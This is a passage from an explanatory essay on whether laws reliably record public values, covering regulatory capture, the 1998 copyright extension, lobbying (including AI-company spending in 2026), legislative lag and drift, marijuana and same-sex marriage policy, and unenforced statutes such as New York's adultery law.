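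Even comments from seemingly neutral parties may not be independent. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched corporate donations to comments on federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Soon after a company gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. When a company's recent grantees had commented too, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's comment. An official who saw a company, a charity and a research institute agree might reasonably have given their shared view extra weight without knowing that the company was funding the other two.

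None of this proves regulatory capture. Businesses might win changes because they know which valve will fail or how long a factory takes to refit, and their comments might improve the rule for everyone. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) complain that scholars diagnose capture too readily, often only because an industry benefited. Under their stricter standard, a researcher must first set out what the public interest required, in a form that critics can challenge, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The researcher must also show evidence that the industry intended this shift and that its actions plausibly caused it.

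By this standard, Yackee and Yackee show that rules moved towards business, but not that they moved away from the public interest. Most of Stigler's truck evidence also falls short, because it links the weight limits to the railways' interests but not to anything the railways did. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a regulation worse but still better than nothing. A weakly captured clean-air rule is still some evidence that people want clean air, though poor evidence of how much they would pay for it.

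The standard for proving capture is demanding for good reason, since accusations are easy to make and hard to refute. But if businesses sent nearly all the comments on a rule, the rule is weak evidence of what the public values, even if every official acted honestly.

### Twenty more years of copyright

The US Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 is one of the few cases with good evidence on all three parts of the standard. The Act added 20 years to American copyright terms, which had been the author's life plus 50 years, or 75 years from publication for works that companies owned. It applied to existing works as well as new ones, so it moved the expiry of copyright in the first Mickey Mouse films from the end of 2003 to the end of 2023. Disney, other film studios, music publishers and the heirs of well-known songwriters lobbied for the extension.

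The statute fits Landes and Posner's account of a bargain. Its second half, which is unrelated to the length of copyright, lets many smaller restaurants, bars and shops play radio and television music without paying royalties. Restaurant owners had wanted this exemption for years, and music licensing organisations had resisted it. Both chambers of Congress passed the combined bill without a recorded vote. The lack of objections could reflect consensus, but Stigler's theory also predicts it when a law costs each voter very little.

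Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books on the internet, challenged the Act in court. Seventeen economists, including five Nobel prizewinners, filed a brief on his side in 2002. Two of the prizewinners were Kenneth Arrow and Milton Friedman, whose politics were far apart. Copyright is supposed to encourage new works, so the economists asked how much encouragement the additional 20 years would provide.

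The added royalties arrive so late that they are worth almost nothing to an author deciding whether to write. If an author lives for 30 years after finishing a book that earns $1 every year, the old law protects the book for 80 years and the new one for 100. At an interest rate *r*, a payment of $1 a year for *n* years is worth (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)/*r* today. With *r* at 7%, the royalties are worth $14.22 over 80 years and $14.27 over 100, so the extension increases the author's reward by about a third of 1%. Most books stop selling long before then, which makes the real incentive smaller still. For works that already existed, the incentive is zero, because a later reward cannot affect whether they were written. The public would pay higher prices for old works, and anyone who wanted to adapt them would have to find the owners and get permission.

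The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 2003 by seven votes to two. The majority held that the Constitution lets Congress decide how long copyright lasts and that judges should not second-guess the wisdom of its choice. In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer used a study prepared for Congress to estimate that only about 2% of copyrights between 55 and 75 years old still earned money. He thought the owners of those copyrights would receive billions of dollars. But even $5 billion over 20 years would come to less than a dollar a year for each American.

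Supporters did have a public-interest argument. In 1993 the European Union adopted a copyright term of life plus 70 years, and it gave foreign works the full term only if their home country did the same. Without the extension, American companies would have lost royalties in Europe. That is a real national interest, and it somewhat weakens the case that this was capture. But it justifies making American readers pay for longer only because European law required a longer term in the United States in return.

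On balance, the case for capture seems strong. The Act moved policy away from the public interest as the economists' brief defined it, and the companies that benefited had openly campaigned for the change. Most Americans probably had no opinion on whether songwriters' great-grandchildren should collect royalties, but an AI system that read the Act as a record of shared values might conclude that they wanted this. By the time the additional 20 years ran out, libraries, technology companies and internet campaigners had organised in opposition, and Congress let works from 1923 enter the public domain in January 2019.

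### What lobbying adds that votes leave out

An election gives a voter whose livelihood depends on a bill the same weight as one who has barely heard of it. Lobbying lets people show how much they care about a bill, and it gives legislators information they could not have found themselves. If a proposed safety rule would close every small slaughterhouse in a county, the owners are the most likely to know.

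Becker (1983), in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, argues that competition between groups also limits the damage lobbying does. When a policy takes more from the losers than it gives to the winners, the losers have more reason to oppose it than the winners have to support it. In the window-glass example, households lose $60 million so that glassmakers can gain $40 million. A less efficient quota that cost households $400 million for the same gain would cost each household $20 a year instead of $3. More households would notice, newspapers would cover it, and an opposing politician could campaign on it. Becker therefore expects the most wasteful policies to fail, other things being equal, and policies that help one group at little cost to others to succeed.

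Groups differ in how well they turn money and effort into political pressure, and Becker's model takes these differences as given. A group that cannot organise will exert little pressure even if its members lose a great deal. The model predicts that lobbying will hold down waste, but not that everyone's interests will receive equal weight.

*Frustrated Majorities* (Hill, 2022) applies a similar idea to ordinary voters. Like the legislator who votes against registering empty houses, candidates who want to win will sometimes side with a minority that cares intensely about an issue. People can show how much they care by making a sacrifice, such as giving money or spending their weekends on a campaign. On this account, some laws that most people oppose in polls are a reasonable response to how strongly people feel. In the earlier example of late-night fireworks, a lobby of tired residents would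 bring the law closer to the town's values.

The defence works best when the act requires about the same sacrifice from everyone. An hour at a public meeting is roughly as much of a sacrifice for a cleaner as for a banker, though the banker may find it easier to get away from work. A $1,000 donation may show that a person on $30,000 a year cares a great deal, but may show almost nothing about how much someone with $30 million cares. A company's spending measures the profit at stake, not how strongly any person feels. The silence of a large group is also hard to interpret, because Olson's theory predicts it even when the members care.

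Lobbying by companies is therefore a different kind of evidence from lobbying by large numbers of people who give up time or a noticeable part of their income. A disability rights statute that followed years of protests by disabled people is good evidence of an intense need, even if polls at the time showed little public interest. The window-glass quota is evidence that five companies would make money from it.

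### AI companies and the law on AI

AI companies now lobby and spend on elections to influence the law that will govern their products. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

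The sums spent on elections are larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by a group that wants tighter limits on political money, counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the November 2026 congressional elections. The money went to groups that do not disclose their donors and to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of candidates.

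The companies disagree about what the law should be. One network of super PACs, Leading the Future, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the two networks took opposite sides in a Democratic primary in New York over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about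 regulation.

Most of this spending seems to have bought little. Leading the Future's largest outlay on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In the closest contests, most of the Republicans whom either network supported also lost. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and quoted observers who thought the companies had realised how unpopular AI had become. These results fit the arguments of Olson and Stigler, because organised interests do best on questions that few people notice, and AI had become a prominent one. On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Such measures are about as close as politics comes to the direct vote that Stigler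 thought would have ended the oil quotas.

Donations to candidates who are certain to win cannot change who sits in Congress, but they could still affect the details of legislation, because they may influence who gets a meeting when a committee is drafting a definition.

Polls show roughly what the public would want from such a law. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a survey in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. The public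 is also wary of rules that AI companies write. According to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43% think such rules mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% think they mainly protect the public.

That suspicion has some basis in Stigler's theory, which predicts that established companies will often welcome regulation if it keeps out competitors. Suppose Congress required a $10 million safety review before the release of any powerful model. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars could easily afford it, but the expense might stop a new rival from starting. The same law could also be what most people want. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. If large developers had also lobbied for the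 review, its enactment would be weak evidence of public support, and the survey would be much better evidence.

The influence of organised interests is harder to judge on whether federal law should override state law. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that two members of the House of Representatives, one from each party, published a draft in June 2026 that would suspend state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Leading the Future wants federal law to override state laws, while the duty of care and the power to block unsafe models resemble what most people tell pollsters they want.

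Only 16% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey would bar states from regulating AI, while 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely and half would let them act until Congress passes federal rules. About two-thirds of voters might therefore accept a law that overrode the states and set serious federal rules in their place. The same override clause without any federal rules would suit about one in six.

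## How far does law fall behind changes in values?

A law can stop matching public opinion even when nobody lobbies to keep it, because people change their minds while the text stays the same. This legislative lag can occur because lawmaking procedures let a few people block a change that most people want, or because legislatures don't have time to repeal outdated laws, even ones nobody would defend. It can also occur when changing circumstances alter the effect of a law whose wording stays the same, which political scientists call policy drift.

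### How a few people can keep a law in place

Political scientists use the term "veto players" for the people or bodies that must agree to a new law. In the United States, these include the House, the Senate, the president and any group of 41 of the 100 senators, which can block most bills by refusing to end debate. Because each can stop a change but none can make one alone, existing law tends to stay in place.

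Suppose a state guarantees new parents 10 weeks of leave. Changing the law requires a majority in both chambers and the governor's signature, and each of the three accepts a change only if it brings the law closer to the number of weeks they prefer. Members of the upper chamber serve long, staggered terms, so its membership changes slowly. The table shows the preferred number of weeks for the median voter (the one with half the electorate on either side), the middle member of each chamber, and the governor.

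| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Lower chamber | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Upper chamber | 8 | 10 | 13 |
| Governor | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Law | 10 | 10 | about 16 |

In year 10 the median voter, the lower chamber and the governor all want more leave, but the upper chamber is content with 10 weeks and blocks any increase. By year 20 the upper chamber prefers 13 weeks. It will now accept anything up to 16 weeks, which is as far from 13 as the current 10, so the law jumps by about six weeks in one session.

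In general, a law cannot change while it lies between the lowest and highest positions of the veto players, because any change would take it further from what one of them wants. The 10-week law's survival to year 10 is therefore not enough to tell whether the median voter wanted 10 weeks or 25.

Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, summarises the political scientist George Tsebelis's account of when such deadlock is most likely. Policy is more stable when more players must agree to a change, when they are further apart ideologically, and when each is more united internally. Hacker thinks that large changes in legislation were particularly difficult in the United States in the 1980s and 1990s, when power was often split between increasingly polarised parties.

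### Laws that nobody gets round to changing

Many outdated laws survive even though nobody objects to changing them, because legislators have more urgent things to do. Members of the US Congress introduce well over 10,000 bills in a typical two-year term and enact a few hundred.

Suppose a legislature has 1,000 outdated provisions and time to revise 40 a year. Even if no other law went out of date, revising them all would take 25 years. Legislators are also unlikely to start with the provisions that least fit what people now want. A scandal or a determined lobby gets a provision revised sooner, while one that mildly annoys many people can wait indefinitely. Checking whether anyone has tried to repeal a provision helps distinguish this kind of neglect from deadlock.

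### Drift

Inflation causes the simplest kind of drift. If prices rise by 3% a year, a $500 fine loses half its real value in about 23 years, although the wording of the statute stays the same. Someone comparing it with a newer $1,000 fine for another offence might wrongly conclude that people had always thought the second offence twice as bad.

Technology can have the same effect. Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act in 1986, when storage was expensive and people usually downloaded their email to their own computers. The Act required investigators to get a warrant to read a message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less. For older messages they could use a subpoena, which does not need a judge's approval. Legislators treated a message left on a company's computer for six months rather like abandoned property. In the 2000s, companies began to offer free email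 accounts with ample storage, and people kept years of letters, medical results and photographs in them. The weaker protection for older messages then applied to most of their private correspondence.

In 2013 even the Justice Department told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat older messages differently. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 for a bill to require a warrant for messages of any age. The bill's Senate sponsors withdrew it after other senators proposed amendments to give investigators easier access to other records. Agencies that cannot obtain warrants, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, had also objected to the bill. The rule, which had become outdated through drift, stayed in force because veto players blocked the change.

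With drift, a law can come to misrepresent people's values even though those values have not changed. The 180-day rule rested on legislators' factual belief in 1986 about which messages people had abandoned, and that belief stopped being true. An AI system that took the rule as a record of values would wrongly conclude that Americans care little about the privacy of old messages, which the legislators themselves probably didn't think.

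Drift can also be deliberate. Hacker gives the example of a 1974 statute on pensions and other workplace benefits. A little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly, and companies rushed to set up such plans. The clause later hindered states that tried to extend health insurance to more people. To keep the exemption, employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was fairly easy because the subject was complicated and they lobbied well.

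Hacker argues that opponents of the American welfare state often used this strategy. The main programmes were too popular to cut openly, but opponents could block updates that would have extended the programmes to new risks, such as less stable jobs and more single-parent families. The unchanged statutes suggested a steady public commitment to social insurance, while the protection people received was shrinking. Hacker adds that employers and officials sometimes use a law for new purposes without any amendment, so the text can also be a poor guide to what a policy does.

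### How quickly states follow opinion

Individual cases can't show how long law usually takes to catch up, because people tend to remember the extreme ones. The political scientists Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw measured the delay across the American states from 1936 to 2014.

*The Dynamics of State Policy Liberalism, 1936-2014* (Caughey and Warshaw, 2016) combines data on 148 policies into a yearly score for how liberal each state's policies were. Its statistical model infers a state's liberalism, which can't be observed directly, from the state's policies, much as an examiner infers ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. The model lets how much a policy reveals about a state's liberalism change over time. For example, a law letting women serve on juries would have distinguished liberal states from conservative ones in the 1930s, but not once every state had one.

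They estimated public opinion with a method like the one Lax and Phillips used for their 39 policies, extended to cover many years. Few pollsters asked the same questions in 1936 and 2014, and early national polls reached only a handful of people in most states. The model therefore pools answers to many different questions and uses data from neighbouring years to inform each year's estimate.

Caughey and Warshaw (2017), in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, then found that opinion in a state predicted later changes in its policy on economic issues and especially on social ones. Because the opinion came before the change, the result is less open to the objection that people had simply come to accept whatever the law was. But policy moved only a little in any one year, so large shifts took many years. *Dynamic Democracy* (2022), their book on the same research, describes state governments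 as sluggish in the short term and much more responsive in the long term.

A simple model shows how small yearly changes in policy add up. Suppose public opinion shifts once and then stays the same, and each year policy closes a fixed share of the remaining gap between them. Any rates used here are illustrative, not Caughey and Warshaw's estimates.

| Share of the gap closed each year | Years to close half of it | Years to close 90% of it |
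|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 |
| 20% | 3 | 10 |

Their description of change that accumulates over many years suggests one of the slower rates of adjustment. If opinion keeps moving, the law never catches up. For example, if policy closes 10% of the gap each year while opinion rises one point a year, policy eventually trails opinion by a steady nine points.

They also found that states with direct democracy, in which citizens can put laws to a popular vote, did not respond faster. Since such votes bypass the legislature and the governor, this is some evidence that veto players are not the main reason for delay in the states, though they may matter more in Congress. Changes in party control accounted for only a fraction of the response. Much of it came from politicians already in office who adapted to the public's views, so policy can begin to change before voters replace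 anyone. Responsiveness has increased over the decades, and MIT News reports that it was stronger outside the South.

This research measures opinion and policy on different scales, so a strong response does not mean that policy ended up where the public wanted it. Checking that requires comparing particular laws with polls about them, as Lax and Phillips did when they found the low rate of agreement. However, Warshaw told the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that state policy had also become more representative of state publics over time.

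### Reading the direction of change

If law follows opinion slowly, recent changes in the law give information about what voters want that the current law alone does not. Suppose a state's housing policy and its voters' wishes are both placed on a scale from 0 to 100, and policy has moved from 40 last year to 42 now. If policy closes 10% of the gap each year, a rise of 2 points means the gap was 20, so voters want about 60. An estimate based only on the current law would be about 42.

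The estimate of 60 depends heavily on the assumed rate of 10% a year. At 20%, the same rise would put voters at 50, and at 5% it would put them at 80. Even if 10% is right, a one-point error in measuring the rise would shift the estimate by 10 points. It is therefore safer to infer only that voters want more protection than they have, and to check several years of changes before estimating how much more.

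This inference also needs more than one law. A single statute often changes all at once. The parental leave law, for example, stayed the same for 20 years and then changed sharply, and the direction of the change was not visible beforehand. Across fifty states or a hundred related statutes, however, some laws will be close to changing at any time, and those that do change show which way opinion leans.

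### Marijuana and same-sex marriage

Marijuana and same-sex marriage are useful tests because Gallup has asked Americans about both for decades, and support for legalizing each first reached half the public in the same year.

| | Marijuana | Same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Federal restriction | Controlled Substances Act, 1970 | Defense of Marriage Act, 1996 |
| Public support for legality at about that time | 12% (1969) | 27% (1996) |
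| First Gallup poll with at least half in favour | 2011 | 2011 |
| Nationwide change | Medical use only, April 2026 | June 2015, by court ruling |
| Support at about that time | 64% (2025) | 60% (2015) |

When Congress restricted marijuana in 1970, the law matched public opinion well. The Act put the drug in Schedule I, the strictest category, for substances with no accepted medical use, according to the Congressional Research Service. *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (Cerda and Gramlich, 2026) reports that support for legal use rose from 12% in 1969 to 28% in 1977, then stalled, standing at 25% in 1995. It doubled to 50% by 2011, and Gallup has found a majority in favour in every poll since 2013.

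State laws followed. California allowed medical use of marijuana in 1996, and Colorado and Washington allowed recreational use in 2012. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia allowed both, another 24 states had some kind of medical programme, and only Idaho and Kansas had neither. Federal law took much longer to change. On 23 April, 30 years after California's vote, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved state-licensed medical marijuana and approved medicines containing the drug to Schedule III, which carries lighter controls.

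Recreational marijuana was still in Schedule I in late 2026. The executive branch can reschedule a drug without a new statute, but even this process had already taken more than three years. *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026), by NORML, a group that campaigns for legalisation, traces the process to a 2023 recommendation by the Biden administration. Hearings planned for January 2025 never took place, and new ones ran in the summer of 2026. Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026) reports that the parties were still filing arguments in early November, and the judge had not yet made a recommendation. Even if marijuana moved to Schedule III, making, selling and possessing it for recreation would remain federal crimes, according to Congressional Research Service advice quoted by Marijuana Moment, a news site.

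In 2025, the federal statute treated marijuana as having no accepted medical use. In January 2026, 88% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that it should be legal at least for medical purposes. The size of the majority for recreational use is less certain, because it depends on the question. Pew offered medical use alone as a separate answer, and 55% chose legalising both medical and recreational use. When Gallup asked only whether use should be legal, 64% said yes.

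The direction of change in state law was a much better guide to public opinion, but it lags too. Gallup found that support for legalization fell from 70% in 2023 to 64% in 2025, yet the federal government loosened its marijuana rules in 2026. Pew's survey suggests that some people in the more permissive states think the change has gone far enough. Where recreational use is legal, 25% of adults say their state's marijuana laws are not strict enough and 7% say they are too strict. Where marijuana is illegal or allowed only in medical products low in THC, 10% say the laws are not strict enough and 40% say they are too strict.

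Law can move away from a value while the public is moving towards it, if opponents of that value expect to lose later. Same-sex marriage is an example. In 1996, when about two-thirds of the public opposed same-sex marriage, Congress defined marriage for federal purposes as between a man and a woman, by large majorities in both chambers. Support rose to around 40% by the mid-2000s, while state law mostly moved the other way. Massachusetts began to marry same-sex couples in 2004 because its highest court required it, but by 2012 voters in 30 states had written bans into their constitutions. Most people still opposed same-sex marriage when most of the bans passed. Supporters of the bans also had a reason to act quickly, since a constitutional amendment would bind state courts and be hard for a later majority to repeal.

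In November 2012, Maine, Maryland and Washington became the first states to approve same-sex marriage by popular vote. By June 2015 same-sex couples could marry in 37 states, in most of them because of court rulings, and the Supreme Court then extended the right to the whole country.

National law changed four years after support for same-sex marriage reached half the public. Fifteen years after support for legalizing recreational marijuana reached the same level, national law still had not changed. Opinion followed a similar path on both questions, so the difference probably has more to do with whether the law could be changed without Congress. Same-sex couples could claim a constitutional right. Marijuana users had little prospect of doing so after 2005, when the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban even home-grown marijuana for medical use. The length of the lag depends partly on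 legal details unrelated to how strongly people hold a value, and no single discount for a law's age would have suited both cases.

### What delay filters out

Delay helps someone who wants to learn people's lasting values from the law, rather than their mood in a particular month. In the model where policy closes 10% of the gap each year, suppose opinion jumps by 20 points after a frightening crime and returns to normal two years later. Policy moves by less than 4 points before it starts to drift back. If the jump is permanent, policy moves by 13 points in ten years. A slow legal system in effect averages opinion over many years, with the most weight on recent ones. This reduces random error but introduces a bias whenever opinion is moving steadily in one direction.

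The defence assumes that legislatures are slow to pass laws as well as to repeal them, but they sometimes pass laws quickly. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. When legislators pass a law in a panic, the procedures that usually stop short-lived opinions from becoming law make it hard to repeal. Congress partly guarded against this by setting 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire in 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and that calmer vote is better evidence of what the public would accept than the vote in 2001.

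The law as courts and agencies apply it also lags less than the text of statutes suggests. In 2010 a federal appeal court held that the Constitution requires investigators to get a warrant to read stored email, whatever its age, and large providers began to insist on one. The text of the 180-day rule had not changed, but investigators could no longer make much use of it. Judges have also revised their reading of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", as economists' views changed. In 1911 the Supreme Court read the Act as banning manufacturers from setting minimum retail prices, and in 2007 it dropped that ban.

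The lag is therefore smaller when court decisions and agency orders are counted along with statutes. But most of the officials who make these updates are unelected, and the updates may reflect expert opinion more than public values. Few people have views on minimum retail prices, for example. American agencies have also had less freedom to update old statutes since 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

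### Should judges revise obsolete statutes?

Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor and later a federal judge, proposed a more open way to update the law in *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982). American courts once made most of the law governing private disputes, and they could revise an old rule when it no longer made sense. In the twentieth century, legislatures replaced much of this judge-made law with statutes. A statute stays in force until the legislature repeals it, and the veto players make repeal difficult, so the country accumulated laws that could not have passed a new vote.

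Calabresi suggested that courts treat old statutes much as they treat their own precedents. A judge would ask whether a statute still fitted the surrounding law, including newer statutes and recent rulings, and whether it was likely to have majority support. If it failed both tests, the court could revise it, refuse to apply it, or press the legislature to reconsider. The legislature could pass the old law again if it disagreed. The supporters of an outdated law, rather than its opponents, would therefore have to assemble a majority. Calabresi also argued that judges already updated statutes by straining their wording or stretching the Constitution, and that it would be better to update them openly.

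The main objection is that judges would apply their own values. Federal judges keep their jobs whether or not they gauge public opinion correctly, so they lack the incentive that McAdams thought made legislators good at gauging it. Waldron's outvoted citizen could also complain that a court had given its own members more than an equal say. Calabresi's answer was to have judges follow the surrounding law instead of their own preferences. But some of that law is also outdated or shaped by lobbying, and a judge has to decide which parts of it express the principle that matters.

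The legislature's power to reverse a court is also weaker than it sounds. In year 10 of the parental leave example, a court might decide that 10 weeks was obsolete and substitute 17. The median voter and the lower chamber would prefer 16, but the governor, who wants 18, would veto any reduction. The veto players that had protected the outdated law would protect the court's guess in the same way, whatever figure it chose between 10 and 18.

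Calabresi's proposal would still make it easier to infer values from law. A court that openly declared a statute obsolete would have to explain why it thought the public no longer supported the statute, and others could check that explanation against polls. Under the present practice, a judge can reach the same result by straining the statute's wording, and readers may never learn that the law has changed, or why.

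## What do unenforced laws show?

An unenforced law looks the same in the statute book as one that police apply every day. What it shows about people's values depends on why it hasn't been repealed.

Repealing an unenforced law is often riskier for a legislator than leaving it alone. A vote to legalise something unpopular gives an opponent material for an advertisement, whereas few voters notice an unused ban. A law that survives for this reason shows that legislators feared a backlash, not that most people want the ban. In other cases, people want the law as a public statement that some conduct is wrong, but don't want anyone to go to jail for it. The law is then good evidence that people disapprove of the conduct, but poor evidence of how they think offenders should be treated. A court may also have made the law unenforceable, so that even people who dislike it have little reason to campaign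 for its repeal.

### Adultery in New York

New York made adultery a crime in 1907, punishable by up to three months in jail. Fortune (2024) explains that states passed such bans to make divorce harder, at a time when a legal separation required proof that a spouse had cheated. So even when it was new, the law may have reflected views about divorce as much as views about affairs.

Police arrested a couple under New York's adultery law within weeks of it taking effect, but the law later fell almost entirely out of use. According to WNYC's *It's illegal to cheat on your spouse in NY* (2024), only 10 people since 1979 had faced adultery as the most serious charge in their case, or about one every four or five years. If 1% of the state's roughly 7 million married people had an affair each year, there would be 70,000 offences a year.

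In the 1960s a state commission called New York's adultery ban nearly impossible to enforce. Legislators at first agreed to drop it, but they put it back after a politician argued that repeal would look like endorsing infidelity. The legislature passed a repeal by a large margin in 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that November (KNPR, 2024).

The repeal probably didn't reflect a new tolerance of affairs, since Gallup has found for more than two decades that around nine in ten Americans consider them morally wrong. New Yorkers disapproved of adultery, as the old statute suggested, but they didn't want to jail people for it. Sixteen other states still had adultery laws when New York repealed its own, but that is little reason to think their residents feel differently about cheating than New Yorkers do.

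### Bans that courts had already struck down

Alabama's 1901 constitution barred the legislature from allowing marriage between a white person and a Black person. The US Supreme Court voided all such bans in 1967, but the clause stayed in Alabama's constitution until November 2000, when about 59% of voters chose to remove it and more than half a million people voted to keep it.

Voting to keep the clause couldn't prevent any marriages. Some people may have misread the question or voted against every amendment, but it is hard to explain two in five votes that way. Many of these voters probably wanted the constitution to go on condemning interracial marriage. The legal text didn't show how divided the state was, either before or after the vote. Until 2000 it suggested that Alabama as a whole opposed these marriages, and afterwards it gave no sign that a large minority still did.

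Referendums are harder to interpret when they combine several questions. In 2004 Alabama voters narrowly rejected an amendment to remove another void clause, which required racially segregated schools. The amendment would also have deleted a statement that nobody had a right to education at public expense, and opponents warned that this would lead to higher taxes. The result doesn't show how many voters wanted to keep the segregation clause and how many were worried about taxes.

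Bans on same-sex marriage also stayed in state constitutions after the court ruling that voided them. Voters in Nevada repealed theirs in 2020, and California, Colorado and Hawaii followed in 2024. *3 States' Voters Remove Unenforceable Anti-Gay Marriage Provisions* (Religion Clause, 2024) reports early counts of 61% for repeal in California and 64% in Colorado. Virginia voted for repeal in November 2026. *State constitutions with same-sex marriage restrictions after Virginia vote* (McFall, 2026) lists 26 state constitutions that will still contain a restriction once Virginia's amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027. They include Oregon's and Alabama's, although support for same-sex marriage is far higher in Oregon.

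Good Good Good's *Virginia voters enshrined marriage equality into the state's constitution* (2026) reports that 57% of voters backed repealing the ban on same-sex marriage, the same share that had backed the ban in 2006. Opinion had reversed in 20 years while the text stayed the same. Part of the delay was procedural, because both chambers of Virginia's legislature must approve an amendment twice before it goes to voters. Party politics probably contributed too. In a 2024 survey, 68% of Virginians said same-sex couples should be able to marry, but only eight Republicans in the 140-seat legislature voted for the amendment on final passage. Support has been falling among Republicans nationally, so a Republican legislator may have had more to fear from a primary challenger than from the general public.

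The repeal won less support than same-sex marriage had in the survey. Some people who accept it may have seen no need to change a clause that had no effect, and opponents tried to link the amendment to more divisive issues. So the vote probably understates how many Virginians accept same-sex marriage.

We can use these repeals to estimate roughly how much a surviving restriction indicates about public opinion. Before 2020, 31 state constitutions restricted same-sex marriage, and five of those states have since voted to remove the restriction. Suppose that most people support same-sex marriage in 25 of the 31, including all five that voted for repeal. The restriction then remains in 20 of those 25 states (80%) and in all six of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.8 for majority support. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that most people in a state support same-sex marriage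 should therefore lower it only to 44% on learning that the state still has its restriction. A successful repeal is much stronger evidence of public opinion, especially when voters approve it directly.

### How dead letters revive

Campaigners in Virginia also had a practical reason to remove the ban, because it could become enforceable again if the Supreme Court overturned its 2015 ruling. When the Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that it should also reconsider the marriage ruling.

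A dormant law can affect people again when a precedent is overturned, as happened in Wisconsin. Since 1849 it had been a crime there to destroy "the life of an unborn child", except to save the mother's life. Prosecutors used the law until *Roe v. Wade* established the right to abortion in 1973, and then left it alone for half a century. Newser's *1849 Law Doesn't Ban Abortion* (2025) recounts that after *Roe* was overturned in June 2022, clinics stopped providing abortions because they feared prosecution under the old law. They did not resume for more than a year. No legislator had voted for this change, and nothing suggests that public opinion in Wisconsin had turned against abortion that summer.

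In *Kaul v. Urmanski* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled four to three that the state's 1849 law no longer banned abortion. The majority held that the legislature had repealed the ban by implication, and didn't rely on its long disuse. They reasoned that 50 years of later statutes regulated abortion in such detail that they must have been meant to replace the ban. For instance, the legislature had banned abortions after the point at which a fetus can survive outside the womb, which would have been unnecessary if nearly all abortions were still illegal. This later ban also carried a lighter penalty than the 1849 law. Other statutes allowed public funding for abortions after a reported rape, which would have meant funding a crime if the 1849 ban still applied.

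The district attorney who defended the old law argued instead that legislators could not ban most abortions while *Roe* stood, so they regulated the ones they had to allow and kept the ban in case *Roe* fell. Several of the later statutes included a clause stating that they did not make any unlawful abortion lawful. The court found this argument unconvincing as a reading of the law, but it is more plausible as an account of what legislators wanted. Legislators could have passed the same restrictions because they accepted legal abortion within limits or because they opposed it and restricted it as much as they could.

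In 1985 the legislature considered one clause repealing the old ban and another saying that the new law did not repeal it by implication. Either would have settled the question, but legislators adopted neither, which let them avoid a choice that would have angered someone. The missing repeal clause is weak evidence that they supported the ban, because they also declined to protect it.

Justice Annette Ziegler dissented, calling the ruling "a jaw-dropping exercise of judicial will", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Whichever side was right about the law, the court decided by one vote whether a 176-year-old text still applied, so the outcome is very weak evidence of what people in Wisconsin value.

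A similar dispute over a federal law continues. The Comstock Act of 1873 bans mailing obscene material and anything "designed, adapted, or intended for producing abortion". The Intercept (2026) notes that nobody has enforced the Act in decades. Congress removed contraceptives from it in 1971 but kept the ban on mailing abortion items. The Act became important again after 2022 because many American women now end pregnancies with mifepristone, a drug they can receive by mail.

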